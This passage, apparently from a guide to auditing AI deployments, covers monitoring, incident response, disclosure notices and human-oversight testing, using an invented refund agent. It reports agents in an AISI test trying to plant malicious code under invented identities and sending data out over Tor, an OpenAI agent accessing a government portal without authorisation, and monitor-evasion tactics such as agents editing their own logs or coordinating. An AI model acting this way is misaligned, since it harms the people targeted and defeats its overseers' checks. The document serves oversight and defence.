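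OpenAI tested its whole-run monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. Replay is a good method because it starts from real failures, but the model may behave differently the second time. OpenAI gave no counts, so outsiders can't calculate a catch rate. It also reported no serious circumvention in the weeks since it had restored limited internal access. That account appeared on 20 July 2026, the same day OpenAI linked its own agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face, so the claim of no serious circumvention can't have covered every agent the company was running.

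Known cases should include the kinds that monitors tend to miss. Arora lists four of them in The Indian Express, and each has a possible counterpart at the invented retailer:

- **Slow, persistent attempts.** The agent makes slightly too generous decisions for weeks, none of them large enough to stand out.
- **Coordination between agents.** The refund agent and the marketing team's credit agent both compensate the same customer, and each payment looks normal on its own.
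- **Changes to the agent's own records.** The monitor reads a log that the agent can edit.
- **An authorised tool used for an unintended purpose.** The agent edits a delivery date with the tool meant for addresses.

A monitor that examines one action at a time is poorly suited to catching the first two. The retailer could check for them using totals per customer and per week from the payment ledger.

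A correct alarm is useless if the person who reads it dismisses it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. This mistake is easy to make when real problems are rare, because most alarms are then false. At the invented retailer, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm would be right 85% of the time. A second person should therefore recheck some of the dismissed alarms each month.

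These losses multiply. If 95% of the retailer's unauthorised actions reach the monitor, the monitor catches 90% of those, and reviewers correctly confirm 85% of the real alarms, then

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 73%

of unauthorised actions lead to a response, or about 15 of the 20. The retailer should publish the 73%, because the 90% describes only one link in the chain. There are few outside figures to compare it with. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

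### How quickly does anyone respond?

Two delays matter, the time from an agent's action to the alarm and the time from the alarm to the response. An organisation can respond very quickly once an alarm is raised but take too long to raise it. An incident in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows the difference.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that AISI ran 122 times across seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that were outside the test's scope and aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through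 Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

The hour is impressive, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, up to three days before the alarm. General security monitoring raised the alarm, because AISI had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran. AISI acknowledges that such a monitor could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now introducing one. An outside maintainer of the software project had refused the malicious code, and AISI says its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

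Spot checks would have worked well here, because the behaviour was much more common than unauthorised refunds are in the invented example. A random sample of 30 of the 122 completed runs would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10.

Other incidents show a similar gap between the two delays. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained a separate misuse of its models by contractors within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access route had been open for several weeks, and the company learned of the misuse from an outside tip. Affected outsiders may wait even longer to find out. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and the agency concerned heard about it on 10 September. When an organisation says that it contained an incident within an hour, a checker should ask whether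 that hour is counted from the start of the incident or from its discovery.

A fast alarm is useful only if the person who receives it has the authority to act on it. Suppose the retailer's monitor raises an alarm at two o'clock on a Sunday morning. The night supervisor sees it, but only the head of customer service can stop the agent, and she won't read her messages until nine. At 14 requests an hour, the agent handles almost 100 more requests by then. The retailer could let the supervisor stop the agent, or have the software stop it after certain alarms. Either way, it has to decide beforehand which alarms justify a stop.

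Infosecurity Magazine recommends a tested procedure that halts the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels any queued actions. The retailer can test this with a drill. Someone stages an unauthorised action during a night shift, without warning the staff on duty, and measures the time until the agent can no longer pay anyone. If the supervisor presses stop after four minutes but queued payments still go out, the retailer has failed the drill.

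## Checking that transparency promises are kept

Transparency promises concern what people outside the company get to know. Companies use "transparency" to mean at least three things: telling people when they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-made content, giving people the true reason for a decision, and publishing information about the system. Each promise needs its own test, because the invented retailer could clearly tell every caller that they are dealing with AI and still give false reasons for its refusals.

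### Notices, channel by channel

The retailer claims that every customer gets a notice that they are dealing with AI before the agent's first message. Suppose that a checker draws 300 of a month's conversations at random and finds two without the notice:

| Channel | Conversations sampled | Without the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Web chat | 210 | 0 |
| Email | 78 | 0 |
| Telephone | 12 | 2 |

The telephone line almost certainly has a fault of its own, because both customers who didn't get the notice were telephone callers. Only 12 of the 300 conversations were telephone calls, so if the two failures had fallen at random, the chance of both being calls would be (12 × 11)/(300 × 299), or about 1 in 680. The failures look like isolated errors if the report gives only the overall figure, that 99.3% of customers got the notice.

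The claim allows no exceptions, so it has already failed. The retailer still needs to know how many callers the fault affects, and 12 calls are too few to tell. The fault appeared in two of them, or 17%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%. If 400 of the month's 10,000 requests came by telephone, between 8 and about 190 customers didn't know they were talking to a machine.

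Small channels, like refusals, need their own sample. If one call in six lacks the notice, a sample of 12 calls has an 11% chance of including no such call, while a sample of 30 has a 0.4% chance. The checker should therefore take at least 30 conversations from every channel and at least 30 in every language the agent speaks. The retailer planned to rely on a log of what appeared on the customer's screen, but callers have no screen, so somebody has to listen to recordings of the phone calls.

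Recordings and logs cover only what the retailer's own systems captured. In a *test purchase*, a checker poses as an ordinary customer, buys something, asks for the money back and writes down what happens. A consumer group or a regulator can do this without the company's help. At the invented retailer it might go like this:

1. Testers buy goods under ordinary names and addresses, so that neither the staff nor the model has an easy way to recognise a test.
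2. They ask for refunds in every channel and language, at different hours, and by awkward routes, such as starting a chat with a person who then hands over to the agent.
3. They note the exact words of any notice and whether it came before the agent's first message.
4. Partway through, they ask whether they are talking to a person.
5. Afterwards, the checker compares their notes with the retailer's log of the same conversations.

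The last step tests the log as well as the notice. Suppose the opening announcement finishes before calls forwarded from the retailer's shops are connected to the agent, so those callers never hear it. The log would still show a notice for each of those calls, and sampling the log would never reveal the fault.

### What counts as a notice

A tester has to know which words are good enough. In the EU, the rule comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads it. They don't bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are much more specific than the article itself. Applied to a refund agent, they give roughly these verdicts:

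| What the customer sees or hears | Enough on its own? |
|---|---|
| A spoken statement at the start of the call that this is an AI-powered assistant | Usually |
| A distinctive tone at the start of the call | No |
| "Hello, I'm Mia, your refund assistant" | No, because "assistant" could mean a person |
| "Services on this website use AI" | No, because it doesn't say which ones |
| "This system uses LLMs" | No, because it names a technology and not what the customer is dealing with |
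| A clause in the terms and conditions | No |

A checker who counted any greeting as a notice would pass Mia, so the retailer's claim should include the approved wording, or at least a rule for deciding which greetings count.

The European Commission thinks that one prominent notice is enough in most cases, but it lists complaints handling among the riskier settings where reminders are likely to be necessary. A refund agent's work is similar to complaints handling, so the retailer would be wise to repeat the notice in long conversations. The system must also disclose what it is when a customer asks, which is the reason for the fourth step of the test purchase. In addition, agents must disclose whom they are acting for. If the invented agent writes to a courier company employee about a lost parcel, the employee should learn that the message comes from an AI system working for the retailer.

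The duty doesn't cover replies that AI drafts and a member of staff properly reviews and sends, but it still applies if a person merely could have stepped in. The retailer could easily abuse this exemption by putting an employee's name on every email and calling it human correspondence. To test whether staff properly review the drafts, a checker can look at how long they spend on each one and how often they make changes.

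New York City may soon require records that would make such checks much easier. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the city's consumer protection agency proposed a rule in October 2026 that would require companies to tell customers that they are talking to an AI chatbot and offer them a way to reach a person. Companies would also have to keep logs of every covered conversation, including the notices given at the start, for three years.

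### Labels on AI-made content

Article 50 requires the provider of a system that generates images, audio, video or text to put a machine-readable mark in the output. The deployer must visibly label deepfakes, as well as text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, things or events and would falsely seem authentic.

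Text is exempt from the labelling duty if a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A spell-check doesn't count as review, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The same page resolves the disagreement over dates described earlier. The extension to 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marks applies only to systems that were on the market before 2 August.

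To test labelling, a checker needs content of known origin. The checker generates a batch of images, looks for the mark in each file, and uploads the images to a platform. The checker then looks for a visible label on each uploaded image and for the mark in a downloaded copy. Suppose that 90 of 100 images carry a mark when they leave the generator, 40 still carry it after the upload, and 25 get a visible label. The generator failed to mark 10 images, the upload stripped marks from 50, and 15 kept their marks but went unlabelled. A count of visible labels alone would not distinguish these three failures. The checker should also upload some genuine photographs, since a platform could otherwise get a perfect score by labelling everything.

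In 2025, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators for *Missing the Mark* and found adequate watermarking in only a minority. The same year, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on large platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them. Both tests came before Article 50 applied, so they are a baseline for later tests and don't measure compliance with it.

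An unlabelled deepfake on a social network doesn't show that the network has broken Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission does not regard a platform that merely hosts other people's content as a deployer, and the Act exempts people who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes. Before calling a missing label a breach, the checker has to find out who made the content, when and why. The platform may still have broken its own published promise to label AI content, which is often easier to test.

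Companies can also sign a code of practice on marking and labelling. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), signing is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code doesn't cover the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, so the invented retailer couldn't rely on it for its telephone notice.

### Does the stated reason change the decision?

Suppose a retailer's AI agent refuses to refund a coat and tells the customer, "You sent it back after the 30-day deadline." That may well be true without being the reason the agent refused. To find out, the retailer can rerun the case in a copy of the system that can't issue payments, changing only the delivery date so that the return is on time. Because the agent's decisions vary, the retailer needs perhaps 20 runs of each version. If the agent refuses 19 times with the real date and twice with the new one, the deadline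 mattered. If it refuses 19 times with the real date and 18 times with the new one, the refusal probably had another cause.

The edit has to be consistent across records. If the tester changes the date in the order record but not in the courier's record, the agent may refuse because the dates don't match.

A true reason can also fail this test. Suppose the coat was worn and returned late, and the policy denies refunds for either. If the tester changes only the date, the agent will still refuse because of the wear, so the tester has to change both facts together. If the agent refuses when either fact remains and pays when both are gone, the stated reason was true but incomplete. This matters to the customer, who might win a dispute about the delivery date and then be refused again because of the wear.

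Causes that the agent never mentions are harder to find. The tester can vary facts that ought to make no difference, such as the customer's name, postcode or tone. If refusals fall from 19 in 20 to 8 in 20 when the same request is worded more politely, the deadline was at most part of the reason. Testers can't vary everything, so a clean result covers only the facts they chose to change. Staff who handle complaints can suggest other facts worth varying.

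Running these tests on a batch of cases gives a rate that the retailer can put in a claim. Suppose that, of 50 refusals, 41 reverse when the tester changes the stated reason, and 5 more turn out to have had another sufficient reason. For the remaining 4 refusals, or 8%, the tester found no sign that the stated reason played any part.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning doesn't always reveal what influenced the answer, so reading it is not a substitute for other checks. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

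Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated. Later work also made the finding look less bleak. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested hints that a model could use only by working through several steps. The written reasoning then became much more revealing. A model can apparently act on an easy cue without mentioning it, but has trouble leaving it out when it must write out its reasoning to use the cue.

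That is only mildly good news for the retailer, because an agent can compare a date with a deadline, or react badly to a rude message, without working through any steps. The agent's reasoning can still suggest which facts to change, but a checker shouldn't accept it as proof of the cause.

### When a missing document proves a breach

New York City's experience suggests that it can be hard to check even whether a company has published something, which sounds like the easiest of the three tests. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results, and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, and in practice each employer decides whether its own tool meets that definition.

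For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching the website of each of 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up mostly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask what the search had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

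Wright and colleagues don't report this as 5% compliance, because they don't know how many of the 391 employers the law covers. The 18 reports would mean 46% compliance if it covered 39 of them, but 9% if it covered 196. They call this "null compliance", because the public can't tell whether an employer without a report has broken the law or had nothing to publish. The employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, might still be looking for an auditor, might have paid for an audit and kept the results private, or might have published a report that the students didn't find.

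The employers' replies show that a report can be missing for various innocent reasons. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two sent reports that the search had missed. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply, so its missing report was a sign that the law was working.

Some unfavorable audits also seem to go unpublished. Audit reports give *impact ratios*, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. US employers try to stay above 0.8 because a lower ratio can attract a discrimination claim. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, auditors said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8 and that some clients had declined to publish audits they paid for. The law sets no minimum ratio, but publishing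 a low one could help someone sue. The published reports therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later searched for every public report up to November 2024 and still found only 44, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

A published audit doesn't prove that a company has complied with the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. These were not proven violations, but the size of the gap suggests that the officials had mostly checked that a document existed. They hadn't used their own enforcement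 workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The auditors also called the city's hotline with test questions about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. Enforcement depended on complaints, so a low number of them was very weak evidence that employers were complying. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

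The city has a similar problem with its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. We can't tell from the list alone whether agencies are reporting better or using more tools.

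A missing document proves a breach when the duty clearly applies to the organisation, the deadline has passed, and there is one agreed place to look. Lawmakers could largely meet these conditions with a public register and a rule that employers without a covered tool must file a statement saying so. An employer that filed nothing would then be in breach whatever its reason, and an investigator could disprove a false statement. The invented retailer can do the same on a small scale. If it promises to publish its breach rate at a fixed web address by the tenth of each month, even in months with no result to report, any customer can check on the eleventh whether it has kept the promise.

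### Do disclosure scores reward paperwork?

Researchers also score AI companies on what they publish. The most detailed example covers eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. The commitments ranged from testing models before release to protecting children. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

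The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Two people separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest. If both awarded points about as often as the final scores do, they would have agreed on half the cases by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.5. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

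Companies got some of the points for doing very little. All 16 got one for joining an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to the same government consortium, but only seven got the point for a forum that shares information about risks. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, though eight of them made no models that produce either. Those eight got four points automatically, worth 13% of the total, the same as Apple's entire score.

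The scores can also be too harsh. On the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The results section also gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores.) A company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to describe how. The companies had also never promised to publish their evidence, except in one commitment on public reporting. A zero therefore means only that the researchers found no proof that the company kept its word.

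These scores reward paperwork to a considerable extent, but I don't think that makes them useless. A published statement gives outsiders something to test, and a company that has described its safeguards in detail is easier to catch when it drops them. Wang and colleagues sensibly recommend that each future commitment specify what evidence would show that a company has met it, and that companies report what they have done, for example after six months.

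*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports annual scores for how open the developers of large AI models are. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The average can also fall because the questions became harder or the list of companies changed, so a fair comparison requires the same companies and the same questions. What developers withhold is more informative. They tend to publish the results of tests for capabilities and risks, but are much less open about the methods, the role of outsiders, and whether the test questions were in the training data. A checker would need these details to judge whether the results mean anything.

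The index also suggests why publishing a ranking has a limited effect. It scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers guess that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

A deployer choosing an agent may get more from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents under six headings: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. The invented retailer couldn't conclude from a blank under "safety" that a provider had skipped its tests, but it could ask about the blank before signing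 the contract, while the provider still has a reason to answer.

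## Testing whether human oversight works

The invented retailer promises that staff can overrule or stop its refund agent. Its records can show that a supervisor approved a large refund before the agent paid it, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake. The retailer can test that by including known mistakes in the work its reviewers check. It can only find out whether they can stop the agent by asking them to do it.

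### What an overseer needs

A supervisor can correct the agent only if she has the right information, enough time, the competence to judge the case, the authority to refuse, and a control that works. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists what the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page covers most of these needs but doesn't mention review time:

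| The overseer needs | Under Article 14, people must be able to | Test at the invented retailer |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and interpret its output correctly | Show an experienced colleague 20 past errors exactly as they appear on the approval screen; if she can't find them, the reviewers probably can't either |
| **Time** | (Not mentioned) | Compare the minutes a careful decision takes with the minutes available in the busiest hour |
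| **Competence** | Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system | Have reviewers decide settled cases without seeing what the agent proposed |
| **Authority** | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Follow up the last 30 rejections: how many did a manager reverse, and did the reviewer get into trouble? |
| **Means to intervene** | Interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt | Run a stop drill |

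A staff rota is enough to test whether supervisors have time to review cases properly. Suppose two supervisors are on duty when 60 large refunds arrive in the busiest hour after a holiday sale. They have 120 minutes between them, but careful reviews at five minutes each would take 300. However competent they are, they will have to skim or keep customers waiting.

Article 14 mainly governs how providers design high-risk systems. People must be able to oversee such a system "effectively", in proportion to its risks, autonomy and context, but the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch or a time limit for stopping the system. Its most specific rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration,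 border control and asylum. *Article 14 at runtime*, written by a developer, interprets the article as requiring a recorded decision for every consequential action, which goes further than the article's wording.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Article 14 probably doesn't cover the refund agent anyway, so the retailer has to set its own standard. Suppose it promises that reviewers will catch at least 90% of the wrong refunds above 200 euros that the agent proposes.

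### Why agreement rates mislead

A retailer might try to check this promise by counting how often reviewers make the right decision. Suppose that 1% of the month's 600 large refunds are wrong, which is 6 refunds. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it is then right 99% of the time. Compare her with a colleague who reads every case:

| | Approves everything | Reads every case |
|---|---|---|
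| Wrong refunds stopped | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Correct refunds rejected by mistake | 0 of 594 | 12 of 594 |
| Agreement with the agent | 100% | 97.3% |
| Decisions that were right | 99% | 97.7% |

The careful reviewer makes more mistakes overall than her colleague, but only she does the job that the retailer promised its customers. Overall accuracy is therefore a misleading measure of their work, just as it is for a monitor that scores well by never raising an alarm.

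People can often overrule an algorithm and still make outcomes worse, yet some policymakers treat frequent disagreement as a sign of real oversight. Ben Green's survey of 41 policies on government algorithms, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), found guidance warning that an algorithm's decisions should count as fully automated if people agree with it too often. But people reviewing the refunds a retailer's AI recommends could meet a disagreement target by rejecting refunds at random. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The retailer should therefore have a second person decide the rejected refunds again and count how many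 of the rejections were right.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests (Anthropic previously put it at 93%) could reflect perfect oversight if only 3% of the requests deserve a refusal.

Approval rates also leave out actions that people have arranged not to be asked about. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and many of those rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. A checker at the retailer should first count how many of the 600 large refunds reached a reviewer, because some didn't during the weekend when a supervisor raised the threshold to 500 euros.

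### Planting known errors

In a *planted-error test*, a checker puts known mistakes into reviewers' ordinary work and counts how many they catch. Airports use the best-known version, *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag as a screener examines it. The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales cite a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors in *One year later*.

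By 2000, manufacturers were building the software into airport machines in the United States. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the software could also generate an image of an entire fictitious bag. The machines would store each screener's responses, and every three months someone would copy them to a disk for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Airports project threat images because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear, as they get used to answering "nothing there". According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the projected images make threats more frequent and give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes how screeners whose monthly score on these images falls below the standard have to take remedial training.

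Reviewers of an AI agent have the same difficulty, since most of what they see is fine. The invented retailer could run the test like this:

1. A checker writes 40 wrong refund proposals, modelled on mistakes that graders have found in the agent's real decisions.
2. The checker gives each one an ordinary-looking customer, order number and explanation, so that it looks like any other proposal from the agent.
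3. Over a quarter, the software mixes them in with about 1,800 real large refunds, at different hours and on different shifts.
4. The payment system refuses to pay them, even if a reviewer approves.
5. As soon as the reviewer has decided, the screen reveals that the case was planted and what was wrong with it.
6. The checker keeps the planted cases out of the retailer's monthly figures.

Planted errors have to be realistic. If the agent usually fails by misreading a delivery date, catching a planted refund of 40,000 euros for a scarf doesn't show that reviewers would catch the agent's usual errors. The FAA had this concern from the start. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image*, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned a test comparing screeners' performance on fictional and real threats.

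The timing of the planted errors also matters. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes when they were busy, and then fell faster as the shift went on. If the retailer planted all its errors at 9 a.m., it would probably overestimate how many its reviewers catch at 5 p.m.

The test can also change what it measures. The planted cases raise the share of wrong proposals that reviewers see from 1% to about 3%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests whether planted targets also help people find other rare ones. If they do, the retailer's reviewers will be more alert during the test than in a quarter without one. That would help, but the retailer can count on it only if it plants errors all year, not just before the auditor visits.

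### What 26 out of 40 means

Suppose the retailer's reviewers catch 26 of the 40 planted errors, or 65%. A different 40 errors would have given a slightly different figure, so the result needs a range. The usual 95% interval contains every true catch rate *p* for which a result of 65% would not be surprising:

|0.65 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40).

The retailer has broken its promise that reviewers would catch 90% of errors. They missed 14 out of 40, which is consistent with a catch rate *p* of about 50% to 78%. If they really caught 90%, they would miss about 4, and the chance of missing 14 or more would be roughly 1 in 50,000.

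A test result must be well above 90% to show that reviewers are meeting a commitment to catch at least 90% of errors. If they caught 36 of 40 planted errors, the observed rate would be exactly 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 77% to 96%. To rule out a true rate below 90% with 95% confidence, they would have to catch 29 out of 29 (because 0.9^29 ≈ 4.7%) or at least 45 out of 46. With 40 planted errors, they would have to catch all of them.

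If 1% of a year's 7,200 large refunds are wrong, reviewers who catch 65% of those errors will miss about 25, while reviewers who catch 90% will miss about 7.

As with a monitor, the retailer also has to publish the false alarm rate, which here is the share of correct refunds that reviewers reject. Otherwise, reviewers could score 40 out of 40 by rejecting every refund.

Breaking the result down by type of error can show what to fix:

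| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 9 of 10 |
| Return after the deadline | 8 of 10 |
| Second refund for the same item | 6 of 10 |
| Delivery date that contradicts the courier's record | 3 of 10 |

Ten cases of each type are too few for precise rates, but the last row is worth investigating. If the approval screen doesn't show the courier's record, reviewers have to open another program to find the contradiction, and most won't do that for every refund. Adding the courier's date to the screen would probably help more than further training.

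### Protecting customers and staff

Nobody should lose money because a reviewer missed a planted error. The payment system should therefore block payments on the planted cases, using a list that neither the reviewers nor the agent can see, and the checker should confirm that the block works on a single case before starting the test. The checker should also plant errors only in invented requests, because an error in a real customer's request could send her the wrong amount if the reviewer misses it, and would delay her refund if the reviewer catches it. Reviewing 40 invented cases at five minutes each takes more than three hours, so the retailer should avoid scheduling them when customers are already waiting.

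Tests of human oversight also need to protect the staff being tested. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting errors, which they call canaries, for reviewers to catch. They suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also warn that measuring people this way is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge reviewers' performance.

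Each supervisor usually sees too few planted errors to support such judgements. If eight supervisors share the 40 planted errors equally, each gets five. A supervisor who catches three of the five could have a true catch rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a paper on airport screeners, recommends using a large, representative set of images and pooling results until there are enough for statistical analysis. It also recommends allowing for the difficulty of each image, since one screener may have had harder bags. The retailer should publish only the team's result and agree with staff beforehand how it will use the data.

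An organisation can tell reviewers that they will be tested without ruining the test, as long as it doesn't say when. In the Anthropic study described earlier, paid testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured, and they still approved most of the dangerous commands.

### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for oneself. A reviewer may approve a wrong refund because the agent recommended it, or fail to look for a problem because the software raised no alarm. *Approval fatigue* occurs when people receive so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they are approving.

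Green gathers much evidence of automation bias in public services. When London police used live facial recognition, officers judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output don't remove the bias. Explanations can make it worse by leading people to trust wrong recommendations. There are exceptions, such as the staff using a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of its errors.

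Most of the 41 policies assume that people can do this reliably, and Green concludes that they mostly can't. He argues that the policies create a false sense of security and allow agencies to adopt algorithms that they should have fixed or rejected. He would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then win public approval before using it. Green's evidence concerns software that advises officials on one decision at a time, and it predates today's agents. The retailer can't use it to estimate its own catch rate, but it justifies making the retailer prove that the approval step works.

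Evidence about agents is more recent and comes mostly from software development. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked. They mostly reviewed the result afterwards, using four shortcuts that have close equivalents in refund work:

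| Developers' shortcut | Possible equivalent at the invented retailer |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a true account of what it did | Read the agent's summary instead of the order |
| Treat code that passes its tests as correct | Approve because the amount matches the order |
| Skim the output for anything odd | Glance at the name and the total |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Accept its reading of a rule about medical products |

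Not everyone took these shortcuts. One developer said he read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know what the code did. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since agents produce more than anyone could read in full. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most of the 17 gave their agents fairly small tasks. The study can't show how common the shortcuts are, but it suggests where to plant errors when testing oversight. For example, a summary that contradicts the order would test the first shortcut.

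Anthropic's tester study gives some idea of how quickly approval fatigue sets in. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier requests. Part of the drop could come from differences between people, since testers who click through quickly may reach 50 requests sooner. Even early in a session, testers missed more than four out of five dangerous commands, so shorter shifts alone wouldn't solve the problem.

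The retailer can separate the causes by giving reviewers similar errors under different conditions. If reviewers catch errors when they decide a case from scratch but miss them when the agent has already recommended approval, automation bias is the likely cause. The retailer could then have reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. If they catch errors at the start of a shift but not at the end, they need breaks or a change of task. If they miss errors under all conditions, they probably lack information or training.

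Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs that reviewers have stopped thinking, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or complicated cases that take no longer than simple ones. These data take almost no effort to collect, but reviewers can inflate their review times by leaving a case open while they do something else, whereas catching a planted error is much harder to fake.

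### Stop drills

The night-shift exercise described earlier is a *stop drill*, a rehearsal in which someone halts the running agent while a checker records what happens. Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. For example, the button might require a password that has expired.

The retailer claims that any shift supervisor can halt the agent within five minutes, so every supervisor has to try it, including those on night shifts. If all eight succeed once, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%. Four rounds without a failure would lower that upper limit to about 9%.

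The checker should record several times and not only the moment when someone presses stop. One invented drill goes like this:

- 02:00:00: an alarm appears on the supervisor's screen.
- 02:05:00: the supervisor presses stop.
- 02:05:20: the agent stops taking new cases.
- 02:09:40: the last queued payment leaves.

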